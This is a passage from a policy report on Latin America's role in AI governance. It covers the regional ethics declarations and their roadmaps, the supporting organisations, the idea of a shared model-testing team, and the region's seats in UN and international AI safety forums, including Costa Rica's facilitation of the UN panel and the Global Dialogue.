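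However, independent testers need customers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the capacity to evaluate AI develops when there is demand from people who will pay for it. MiJaBench and SESGO lack that demand because nobody has to act on their results. Public buyers could create some demand by requiring vendors to report refusal and error rates in local languages.

Local testing is probably the region's strongest contribution for now, because it produces evidence that others lack and costs little. The Buenos Aires research on AI judges is also a strong candidate, since its methods could be useful to developers anywhere. Neither is yet known to have affected a frontier model.

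The advantage is clearest in Indigenous languages, where developers have few customers and so little reason to pay for tests. Universities in Mexico, Peru and Uruguay have researchers who work on translation for some of these languages. They could start with a few hundred harmful and harmless requests in Quechua, some comprehension questions and native speakers to judge the answers. The same data might help repair an open model. Aziz and colleagues found that the Llama model in their experiments improved only when they used examples in the target language, and Latam-GPT is built on a larger model from the same Llama family.

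## Regional declarations and the organisations behind them

Since 2023, ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean have held three summits on the ethics of AI, in Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo, and adopted a non-binding declaration at each. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, a development bank owned mainly by governments in the region, support the process with advice and money. Governments that cannot afford their own team to test AI models could use this forum to arrange a shared one.

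### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

Twenty countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Saint Lucia and Suriname, signed the Santiago declaration in October 2023 (Radio Nuevo Mundo, 2023). In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), they agreed to study whether they needed new laws on AI and supported sharing computing capacity. They also set up a working group, led by Chile, to prepare for an intergovernmental AI council. The ministers complained that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in global technology governance, and a council might have given them a stronger voice.

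Colombia hosted a separate ministerial meeting in Cartagena in August 2024. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), governments promised to exchange good practice on building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese and to seek coordinated positions in international forums. Most of the other commitments are also to promote, encourage or exchange something, so it would be hard to show that a government had broken one.

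The Montevideo summit, on 3 and 4 October 2024, was more specific. Ministers approved a roadmap with eleven products in five areas: governance and regulation, skills and work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), they also made the summit annual and asked Uruguay to take over the working group from Chile. The declaration does not mention the planned council.

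The third summit took place on 25 and 26 June 2026, more than twenty months later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policy, summarises the outcome in *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). Ministers approved a roadmap for 2026–2027 covering the same five areas, made the working group permanent and again promised to meet every year. The Dominican Republic took over as the group's chair, DiarioDigitalRD reported in *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

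The delay also weakened oversight of the first roadmap. Nearly all the products were due within 12 months, and the working group was supposed to present its progress reviews at the summits. Because there was no summit in 2025, ministers missed their planned opportunity to check on the products.

### How many countries agreed in 2024?

Published counts of countries for 2024 range from 15 to 20, partly because they refer to different meetings. The Cartagena text lists 17 countries. Digital Policy Alert's *Argentina* gives 16, apparently because it leaves out Cuba. The omission may be due to Cuba's reservation about a paragraph thanking organisations that, in Cuba's view, did not represent every country in the region.

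The Montevideo declaration names no countries. Levy Daniel counted 20 at the summit, and Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reported that the 20 participants unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host. But *Latin America and the Caribbean*, a review by the news and technology research centre CNTI, reports that 15 countries agreed to the regional approach and roadmap. The OECD's catalogue of UNESCO initiatives, *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, also names 15. Most likely, 20 countries attended and 15 endorsed the documents.

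| Meeting | Countries | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago, October 2023 | 20 signed | Working group, with a view to an AI council |
| Cartagena, August 2024 | 17 named in the text | Promises to share knowledge and coordinate positions |
| Montevideo, October 2024 | 20 attended, 15 probably endorsed | First roadmap, annual summits |
| Santo Domingo, June 2026 | About 20 | Second roadmap, disinformation specialists |

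Only ten countries appear on all three lists for 2023 and 2024: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Argentina is on the Santiago and Cartagena lists but not the Montevideo one. According to El Cronista, President Javier Milei announced in September 2024, between the Cartagena and Montevideo meetings, that Argentina was dissociating itself from the UN's Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that also covers AI. The timing suggests a wider retreat from such commitments, but it does not prove why Argentina is missing from the Montevideo list.

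The count for Santo Domingo is less precise. The science news service SciDev.Net reported in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* that 20 agreed to the plan. Fernández (2026) reported in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* that more than 20 took part in the debates. A few searches found no list of signatories, so it is unclear whether Argentina returned.

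### Did governments keep their promises?

Governments have rotated the chair as promised, but they have not met every year, which they also promised to do. The later declarations suggest that, after three years, they still have not established the council they discussed in Santiago.

The eleven products are harder to judge. The 2026 declaration credits the first roadmap with progress on regional instruments for governing AI, but the OECD's page on the *Santo Domingo Declaration* identifies no finished product. Several subjects from the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) reappear in the new one.

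| Subject | Promised for 2024–2025 | Promised for 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Subgroup of national institutions | Regional group of specialists, rapid-response playbook |
| Gender | Exchange of experience, practical guide | Open online course |
| Computing | Study of demand and ways to share and finance it | Studies and workshops on infrastructure |
| Data | Recommendations on data for training algorithms | Regional data infrastructure standard |

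The overlap is greatest on disinformation. In 2024 governments promised to have national institutions share measures and develop joint initiatives against AI-amplified disinformation, especially around elections. The specialist group announced in 2026 may add expertise to that work that officials lacked. But it is unclear whether the earlier subgroup ever met, and ministers would have had less reason to announce a new body if the old one had been working well.

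Governments have followed their first study on computing with more studies. The first, in 2024, was meant to identify existing projects and ways to finance shared computing centres. If CAF or a government had completed it, the natural next step would have been to choose and fund a project, but the list of outputs for 2026–2027 includes no such project.

Governments were to carry out the first roadmap with technical and financial help from UNESCO and CAF, but the roadmap has no budget, either overall or for individual products. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a product is late for lack of money, staff or political support.

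According to an order by the Presidencia de Uruguay (2026), the organisers of the Santo Domingo meeting would pay for Virginia Pardo's flight and hotel. Pardo, an official at Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, represented the outgoing chair, and Uruguay budgeted US$279.45 for her daily allowances. This arrangement makes it easier for small countries to attend, but it also lets governments belong to the process without contributing much money.

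### Does the 2026 declaration deal with AI safety?

Levy Daniel's finding that the Montevideo roadmap did not address AI safety is essentially right. The roadmap encourages "safe and responsible" use of AI, but none of its eleven products involves testing a model for dangerous behaviour or preventing loss of control.

The 2026 declaration seems to leave the same gap. The OECD's summary covers disinformation, unequal access and environmental damage but does not mention AI safety, frontier models or model testing. The full declaration could mention safety in passing, but the OECD is less likely to have left a regional testing programme off its list of concrete outputs.

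References to safety are harder to interpret in Spanish. The English version of the Montevideo declaration refers to "ethics, safety and equity", while the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) uses "seguridad", which also means security. Two ministers could agree to support "inteligencia artificial segura" when one means protection from cyberattacks and the other means human control over advanced systems. A definition would help, even if the ministers then chose to work on only one of these problems.

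The ethics forum's governance programme already includes a methodology for designing and supervising AI rules. A common method for testing models would fit within that programme and be useful to regulators, although disinformation is a reasonable priority for elected governments and a forum on ethics does not have to cover every risk.

### What the supporting organisations provide

UNESCO supplies much of the summits' intellectual framework through its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It also supports readiness assessments, trains officials and, with CAF, acts as the working group's technical secretariat. Its continued role is valuable because the chair has already moved from Chile to Uruguay and then to the Dominican Republic. However, the forum is likely to keep UNESCO's priorities unless governments ask for different ones.

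CAF contributes money and practical advice, including a guide to designing AI policies. It helped fund Latam-GPT, so it already supports technical projects as well as meetings. Funding a testing team would be a natural extension of that work, and CAF would be a more regional source of money than the American foundations that fund most of the safety training programmes.

The Inter-American Development Bank lends to governments and gives them technical advice. Its most relevant contribution to testing is the audit it commissioned of Robot Laura, an AI system used in Brazilian hospitals. A requirement for similar audits in its loans for public AI systems would be much stronger than a summit declaration, because a government that ignored the requirement could lose money, and a loan agreement normally remains in force after an election.

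ECLAC provides comparative data through the ILIA index and runs a parallel ministerial process on digital policy. La Estrella de Panamá reports that Brazil now chairs that process, which produced the eLAC2028 agenda in December. The Montevideo declaration calls for coordination with the ECLAC process to avoid duplication. Even so, a small ministry may have to send the same few specialists to both sets of meetings.

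ParlAmericas, an association of the national legislatures of the Americas, trains legislators and helps them compare their work. The UN's Internet Governance Forum also brings them together. According to its *Regional Summit of Parliamentarians* (2024), 30 members of parliament from eight countries discussed AI for two days in Buenos Aires that June. They wanted to develop a common regional position, which is ambitious because legislators mostly do not control their countries' foreign policy. Help with reading an impact assessment or drafting an audit requirement would be more immediately useful to them.

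### Thirty officials in Ecuador

Digital Watch's *Ecuador and Latin America expand skills in ethical AI with UNESCO training* describes a programme in Ecuador for 30 senior officials, including some from the ombudsman's office and the data protection authority. UNESCO organised it with a laboratory at the graduate institute FLACSO. A related 20-hour course, partly online, was for telecoms and electoral officials. UNESCO aimed to train 60 officials in Ecuador and Chile.

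The institutions are well chosen, since an ombudsman may receive complaints about an algorithm and an electoral official may have to deal with a deepfake. The 20-hour course teaches participants to use UNESCO's readiness assessment and plan an ethical AI strategy. That should help them find gaps in laws and institutions, but it does not teach them how to test a model.

No evaluation of the Ecuadorian training seems to be public. An evaluation would need more than attendance figures and a satisfaction survey. UNESCO could give officials a flawed vendor report before the course and another afterwards, and count the faults they found in each. A year later, it could ask their agencies whether anyone had used the training to change a contract, investigate a complaint or reject a system.

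### Why cooperation remains voluntary

The Montevideo declaration emphasises each country's power to set policy according to its own interests and circumstances. Levy Daniel found no mechanism for making governments follow the regional principles. The working group can review progress, but it cannot fine a government or order it to finish a product.

She also warns that a new administration may abandon its predecessor's commitments. Chile is a case to watch. It led the working group under Gabriel Boric, but José Antonio Kast's government now wants a much lighter AI law than Boric proposed. But elections do not explain every change. Milei was already president when Argentina joined the Cartagena declaration. Paraguay joined in Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo, then rejected a similar text in 2026 under the same president, Santiago Peña.

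That text came from a meeting of Ibero-American ministers in Madrid in November. They agreed to create an AI alliance of Latin American countries, Spain, Portugal and Andorra, and sent the proposal to their heads of state and government for adoption (Europa Press, *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA*, 2026). The accompanying declaration listed thirteen priorities for "safe, ethical and responsible" AI (El Día, *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital*, 2026). Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement (Diario Libre, *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital*, 2026). If ministers cannot agree unanimously on broad priorities, they are very unlikely to accept a regional regulator.

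Voluntary agreements have the advantage of letting governments with different views on regulation exchange information, and those that want firmer commitments can make them elsewhere. Uruguay did so in September 2025, when it joined 16 other signatories to the Council of Europe's binding AI convention, according to MercoPress' *Uruguay signs Council of Europe’s Global AI Treaty* (2025).

The working group could make even a voluntary roadmap much easier to check by publishing the responsible country, budget, deadline and finished document for each product. This would not require new legal powers, and journalists and rights groups could then ask a particular minister why something was late.

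### Could the region share a testing centre?

Levy Daniel suggests supporting regional AI safety institutes, drawing on AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury's argument that poorer countries lack the resources of richer ones. The idea suits Latin America because many of its countries share a language. A good set of Spanish medical questions could help ministries in Uruguay, Ecuador and the Dominican Republic, and local specialists could add questions about each country's health system.

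Governments could use the results without agreeing on regulation. Brazil might use a test to check a company's compliance, while Argentina might use it only to choose a supplier.

UNESCO is developing a regional observatory on AI in education with partners including CAF and Chile's national AI centre, as Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education* reports. The observatory is a partial precedent for a testing centre, since it shows that these organisations are willing to support a shared body with a narrow purpose. But it mainly helps governments make policy and train teachers, while a testing centre would also have to negotiate with AI companies and publish results that some of its members might dislike.

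The council proposed in Santiago has not been established, which is a reason not to begin with a large intergovernmental institution. Members would have to agree on its location, leadership and budget before it tested anything. Brazil might also prefer its own institute, since it has a larger market than its neighbours and, as CNTI observes, has often acted somewhat independently of them. Sensitive work would be especially difficult, because dangerous details from tests on biological weapons would be harder to keep secret if more governments had access to them.

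A small team serving a few willing countries has a better chance. At BAISH's proposed rate of $3,000 a month, five people would cost $180,000 a year, or $18,000 for each of ten governments. Experienced evaluators would probably cost more, and computing would be extra, but even three times the $180,000 total would be about what Latam-GPT's backers spent on its first version.

The team could work inside an existing university or research centre and start by testing models already on sale. Three years of funding paid in advance would protect it from the next election, and a written right to publish would keep ministers from blocking results they disliked. CAF could offer to match government contributions, which would quickly show how many governments would pay for the tests. Argentina and Paraguay could use the published results even if they never joined.

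## Latin American participation in global AI safety forums

Latin Americans take part in most global forums on AI safety, usually in small numbers. Costa Rica helped negotiate the rules for the United Nations' two new AI bodies, and a Salvadoran diplomat co-chaired the first meeting of one of them. But no Latin American government belongs to the international network in which AI safety institutes test models together.

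### Who has a seat?

| Forum | Latin American presence | Out of | Route to a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 2: Brazil, Chile | 28 countries | Host's invitation |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 2: Chile, Mexico | 27 countries | Hosts' invitation |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 4: Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | 58 countries | Host's invitation |
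| *International AI Safety Report*, advisory panel | 3: Brazil, Chile, Mexico | 30 countries | Government nomination |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 3: Brazil, Chile, Mexico | 40 members | Application, then UN appointment |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 co-chairs | 1: El Salvador | 2 co-chairs | Appointment by the General Assembly's president |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 0 | 10 founding members | A safety institute or another designated public body |

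Brazilian ministers also spoke at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but this does not show which Latin American governments endorsed the summit's declaration.

These numbers are low, but the region's representation is not far below its share of the world's people (about 8%) or of UN member states (a tenth). Latin American countries made up about 7% of the signatories at each of the first three summits, and Latin Americans hold 7.5% of the seats on the UN panel. Brazil, Chile and Mexico have 13 of the region's 14 places at the summits and on the two expert panels. Uruguay has the other, while Colombia, Peru and Argentina have none.

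### What each forum demands

Whether a country attends a summit depends first on the host. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley in 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report* drew its advisory panel from those countries, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU. Governments that Britain left out therefore also missed the chance to nominate an expert. Once invited, a country mainly needs diplomats who can negotiate a short political text.

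Serving on the report's panel requires technical expertise. Members comment on the report, advise the chair on its content and promote its findings in their home countries, but they do not write it. In July 2025 Brazil's nominee was André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a professor at the University of São Paulo's mathematics and computer science institute, and Chile's was the academic Raquel Pezoa.

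The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more open selection process. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and the United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, taking expertise, region and gender into account, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer.

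Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so a Brazilian member does not represent Brazil's government. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses, and produce an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The UN does not review or approve their findings.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists three Latin Americans. Loreto Bravo directs a data science institute at Chile's Universidad del Desarrollo, Teresa Ludermir works on machine learning and responsible AI at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, and Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico designs optimisation algorithms inspired by biology. All three are established computer scientists, but the list does not describe any of them as a specialist in catastrophic risk or in testing frontier models.

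Africa has eight members, though at least four of them work at universities in Europe or North America. Bravo and Ludermir work in their own countries, so their governments and students can more easily benefit from what they learn. The Caribbean also has a member, Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, who is at a university in the United States.

### El Salvador and the Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual UN meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, an article by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. With so many countries present, attendance alone gave a country little advantage.

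The co-chairs had more influence. The rules require one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and the president of the General Assembly chose Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN. They had to identify the main topics and draft the summary of the discussion. They also invited governments and others to volunteer to lead the thematic sessions, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

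López and Tammsaar (2026) told other participants who wanted to speak to register, governments through the UN's electronic speakers' list and everyone else through an online form. El Salvador also sent its vice-president, Félix Ulloa, as the Presidencia de la República de El Salvador reported in *El Salvador traza ruta hacia el futuro con IA* (2026).

El Salvador's AI law still had no implementing rules a month before the meeting. A co-chair needs to run a fair process and summarise disagreements accurately, which an experienced diplomat like López can do without a national AI regulator. El Salvador's position in Geneva is therefore poor evidence of its capacity at home.

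A side event for Latin American and Caribbean countries seems to have dealt mostly with the benefits of AI and who gets them. An attendee's notes, published by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), record a concern from the Cayman Islands that AI companies were arriving but local people lacked the training for the jobs. Participants asked for knowledge and monitoring, policy dialogue and assistance. Monitoring could include testing AI models, but the request is too general for another government to act on.

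### The network without Latin Americans

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A June 2026 survey of Latin America found no member or observer from the region and identified Kenya as the only member from the Global South.

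Members compare methods, agree on tasks and scoring, and run joint tests, such as the ten-language exercise that left out Spanish and Portuguese. Outsiders can read the published results, but they take no part in deciding which languages and dangers to test, and they do not get practice in finding out why two teams got different answers from the same model. They also lack working relationships that could help when a new model causes problems. Membership would not automatically give a country access to unreleased models, since developers make those agreements with individual institutes.

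A government may not need a finished institute to join, since Australia was a founding member a year before it announced one. Brazil could therefore propose Inmetro's AI centre as its representative without waiting for the proposed AISO institute, and Chile could ask whether CENIA would qualify. Either country could contribute tests in the missing languages, and Brazil already has MiJaBench's Portuguese prompts.

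### How Costa Rica negotiated the UN's AI bodies

The region's best-documented case of influence is Costa Rica's part in creating the UN panel and the Global Dialogue. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement adopted in September 2024, governments agreed to establish both but did not settle how either would work. That November, the president of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead the negotiations. They held the first consultation on 17 January 2025, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

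CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the ambassadors issued a paper outlining the main elements in February, a full draft in March and four revisions between May and July. They put the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. The letter from Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) is dated 17 July, and the deadline was 1 p.m. the next day. The General Assembly adopted a different text on 26 August, so the silence procedure evidently did not end the negotiations.

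The most important change was to what governments would do after the first meetings. The third revision provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The fourth replaced this with negotiations on a declaration. The final text only calls for the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to hold consultations on "common understandings" about priorities. With each version, governments would have to produce less and could agree more easily.

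The two ambassadors still got all 193 member states to accept a scientific panel whose members don't take instructions from governments, and a forum whose agenda includes safe AI and human oversight. The United Nations' record of the adoption, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows what different blocs wanted. The EU had stressed the panel's scientific independence. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, wanted help with building capacity and a real part in decisions, and said it had shown "considerable flexibility".

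It is hard to attribute any particular clause to Costa Rica, because a facilitator's job is to find wording that everyone can accept, which limits how far they can promote their own country's position. No Costa Rican is on the panel. Some outside groups were unhappy with the process. In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), written while the text was still under negotiation, the digital rights group Global Partners Digital doubted that the new bodies' approach would be transparent, effective and based on human rights.

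The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on the panel's members. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, called the new bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

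### A small but experienced team

Costa Rica worked on the AI negotiation with a small mission and shared the work with Spain's mission. The *Mission Staff* page of the Permanent Mission of Costa Rica to the United Nations lists only Chan and two colleagues, although it may omit other staff. One colleague, Ana Maricela Ávila Becerril, has more than 15 years' diplomatic experience and has worked on cyberspace, nuclear policy, arms control and AI, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Ms. Ana Maricela Ávila Becerril*. It is unclear how much of the AI negotiation she handled.

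Chan had 25 years of experience, mostly in diplomacy. The mission's biography, *Ambassador Maritza Chan*, records that she led Costa Rica's negotiations on the Arms Trade Treaty from 2010 to 2015. In 2024 she presided over a UN conference on small arms, where governments agreed to set up a technical group on developments such as 3D-printed weapons. She was also elected that year to chair the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

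Chan (2025) told a UN working group in October that "leadership makes a real difference" in negotiations, and that the experience of those in charge matters. Her own case supports this view, although she has an obvious interest in it. Costa Rica has no AI safety institute and few specialists in frontier risk, but it had diplomats who had worked on related subjects for years.

Her remarks also point to a funding weakness in the AI resolution she negotiated. She recalled that governments had once planned a meeting on sea-level rise "within existing resources" and later found those resources insufficient. The resolution uses almost the same phrase about support staff for the panel and the Dialogue. It leaves travel money for people from developing countries to voluntary contributions, which donors must make public (UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment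 and functioning* (2025)). A small country may therefore have the right to speak in New York or Geneva but lack the money to send an engineer who knows the subject.

Brazil can put AI on the agenda of larger meetings than Costa Rica can host. It held the G20 presidency in 2024 and chaired BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in 2025. BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro that July called in a statement for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. The statement came during the last weeks of the UN negotiations, but its effect on the UN text is unclear, whereas Costa Rica's participation had a clearer result.

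### Why is influence so limited?

Exclusion by hosts explains much of Latin America's limited role in the earliest forums. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a smaller group of leaders adopted a declaration separate from the ministers' statement, and no Latin American country was among them. Nine of the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes came from that group, with Kenya the only exception. Latin American governments were therefore not involved when the network was formed, regardless of any institutions they might have built later.

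This explanation works less well for Paris, where the host invited participants much more widely and only four Latin American countries signed. It doesn't work at all for the UN, where every government could take part in the negotiations and anyone could apply to the panel.

A shortage of specialists is harder to test. About one in 65 applicants to the UN panel succeeded, and at that rate Latin America would need about 195 applications to win its three places. If the region sent far fewer, the main problem was probably a lack of candidates, and if it sent far more, the selection may have worked against Latin Americans. The UN could settle this by publishing the number of applications from each region.

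Specialists would make more difference after a country gets a seat. Costa Rica's success shows that a small diplomatic team can run a negotiation, but that negotiation was about how to set up institutions. If governments later discuss which dangerous abilities a model must be tested for, an experienced facilitator will need advice from someone who has run such tests. The region has a few people who could give that advice, mostly in universities and volunteer groups, but no established way to include them in a delegation.

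The lack of a technical institution is the best explanation for the region's continued absence from the network. Australia's case suggests that a government can join early, but it still needs an office to answer messages, run its share of the tests and attend meetings. None of the region's governments has assigned this work to a public body.

Political division has mattered less so far. Paraguay's vote did not stop the panel, and Mexico and Uruguay said in the debate that they regretted that a vote had been called. Paraguay's earlier support for the regional declarations evidently did not commit it to the same position at the UN. Division would matter more if Latin American governments tried to negotiate as a bloc, for example by asking developers to test models in Spanish and Portuguese before release.

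Latin American governments already speak through a larger bloc, the Group of 77 and China. Uruguay addressed the General Assembly on the bloc's behalf in February 2026 and called for the fair inclusion of developing countries in AI governance. A statement on behalf of so many governments carries weight, but it has to be broad enough for all of them, which makes it useful for requesting training and computing power but poorly suited to proposing a particular safety test.

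### Proposals for a larger role

Okolo and Raji set out the fullest programme for changing this across the Global South. They argue that countries should help create international agreements, not just sign finished ones. They want governments to fund university policy centres, fellowships and local think tanks, and cite AI Safety Asia, which trains civil servants, as a model. They also propose regional AI governance hubs, possibly in São Paulo, and mentoring between experienced and newer policymakers.

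Costa Rica's experience especially supports the mentoring proposal. Chan and her colleagues could teach diplomats from several countries how to keep a technical negotiation moving in a few weeks of training. A team that tests models could teach the same diplomats how to interpret test results and when to distrust them. This would cost little compared with a new institute, but it would help only if ministries kept the trained diplomats working on AI safety.

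The programme's main weakness is that it lacks cost estimates, an order of priority and named institutions to carry it out. It gives a government that can afford only one item no basis for choosing between a fellowship, a think tank and a travel fund. Countries that currently lack money would also have to pay for much of the programme. Okolo and Raji suggest "AI development bonds", but investors expect repayment with interest, and training negotiators does not produce revenue. Taxpayers would have to repay the bonds, which would only spread the cost over time.

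Okolo and Raji's proposal for rotating leadership is partly in place. The UN resolution reserves one of the Dialogue's two chairs for a developing country each year, and one of the panel's two elected co-chairs must also be from a developing country. Okolo and Raji's information runs to July 2025, just before the resolution passed. They list Peru's 2023 AI law among the region's pending bills, so some of that information was already out of date. El Salvador's turn as co-chair suggests that rotation gives a country influence over the agenda but does not provide it with technical proposals to add.

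They also want clear measures of inclusion. Counting how many proposals from Latin American delegations were kept in the final text, or how many tests from the region other governments adopted, would be more useful than counting seats. The UN could publish the first figure from its negotiating drafts, and the network's members could report the second.

The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, where the co-chairs must seek common understandings on the priorities for AI governance. Governments may decide later that year whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. A few Latin American countries could bring one specific request, such as including Spanish and Portuguese in international safety tests, and a specialist who can explain how to do it. They could present MiJaBench's prompts as an example.
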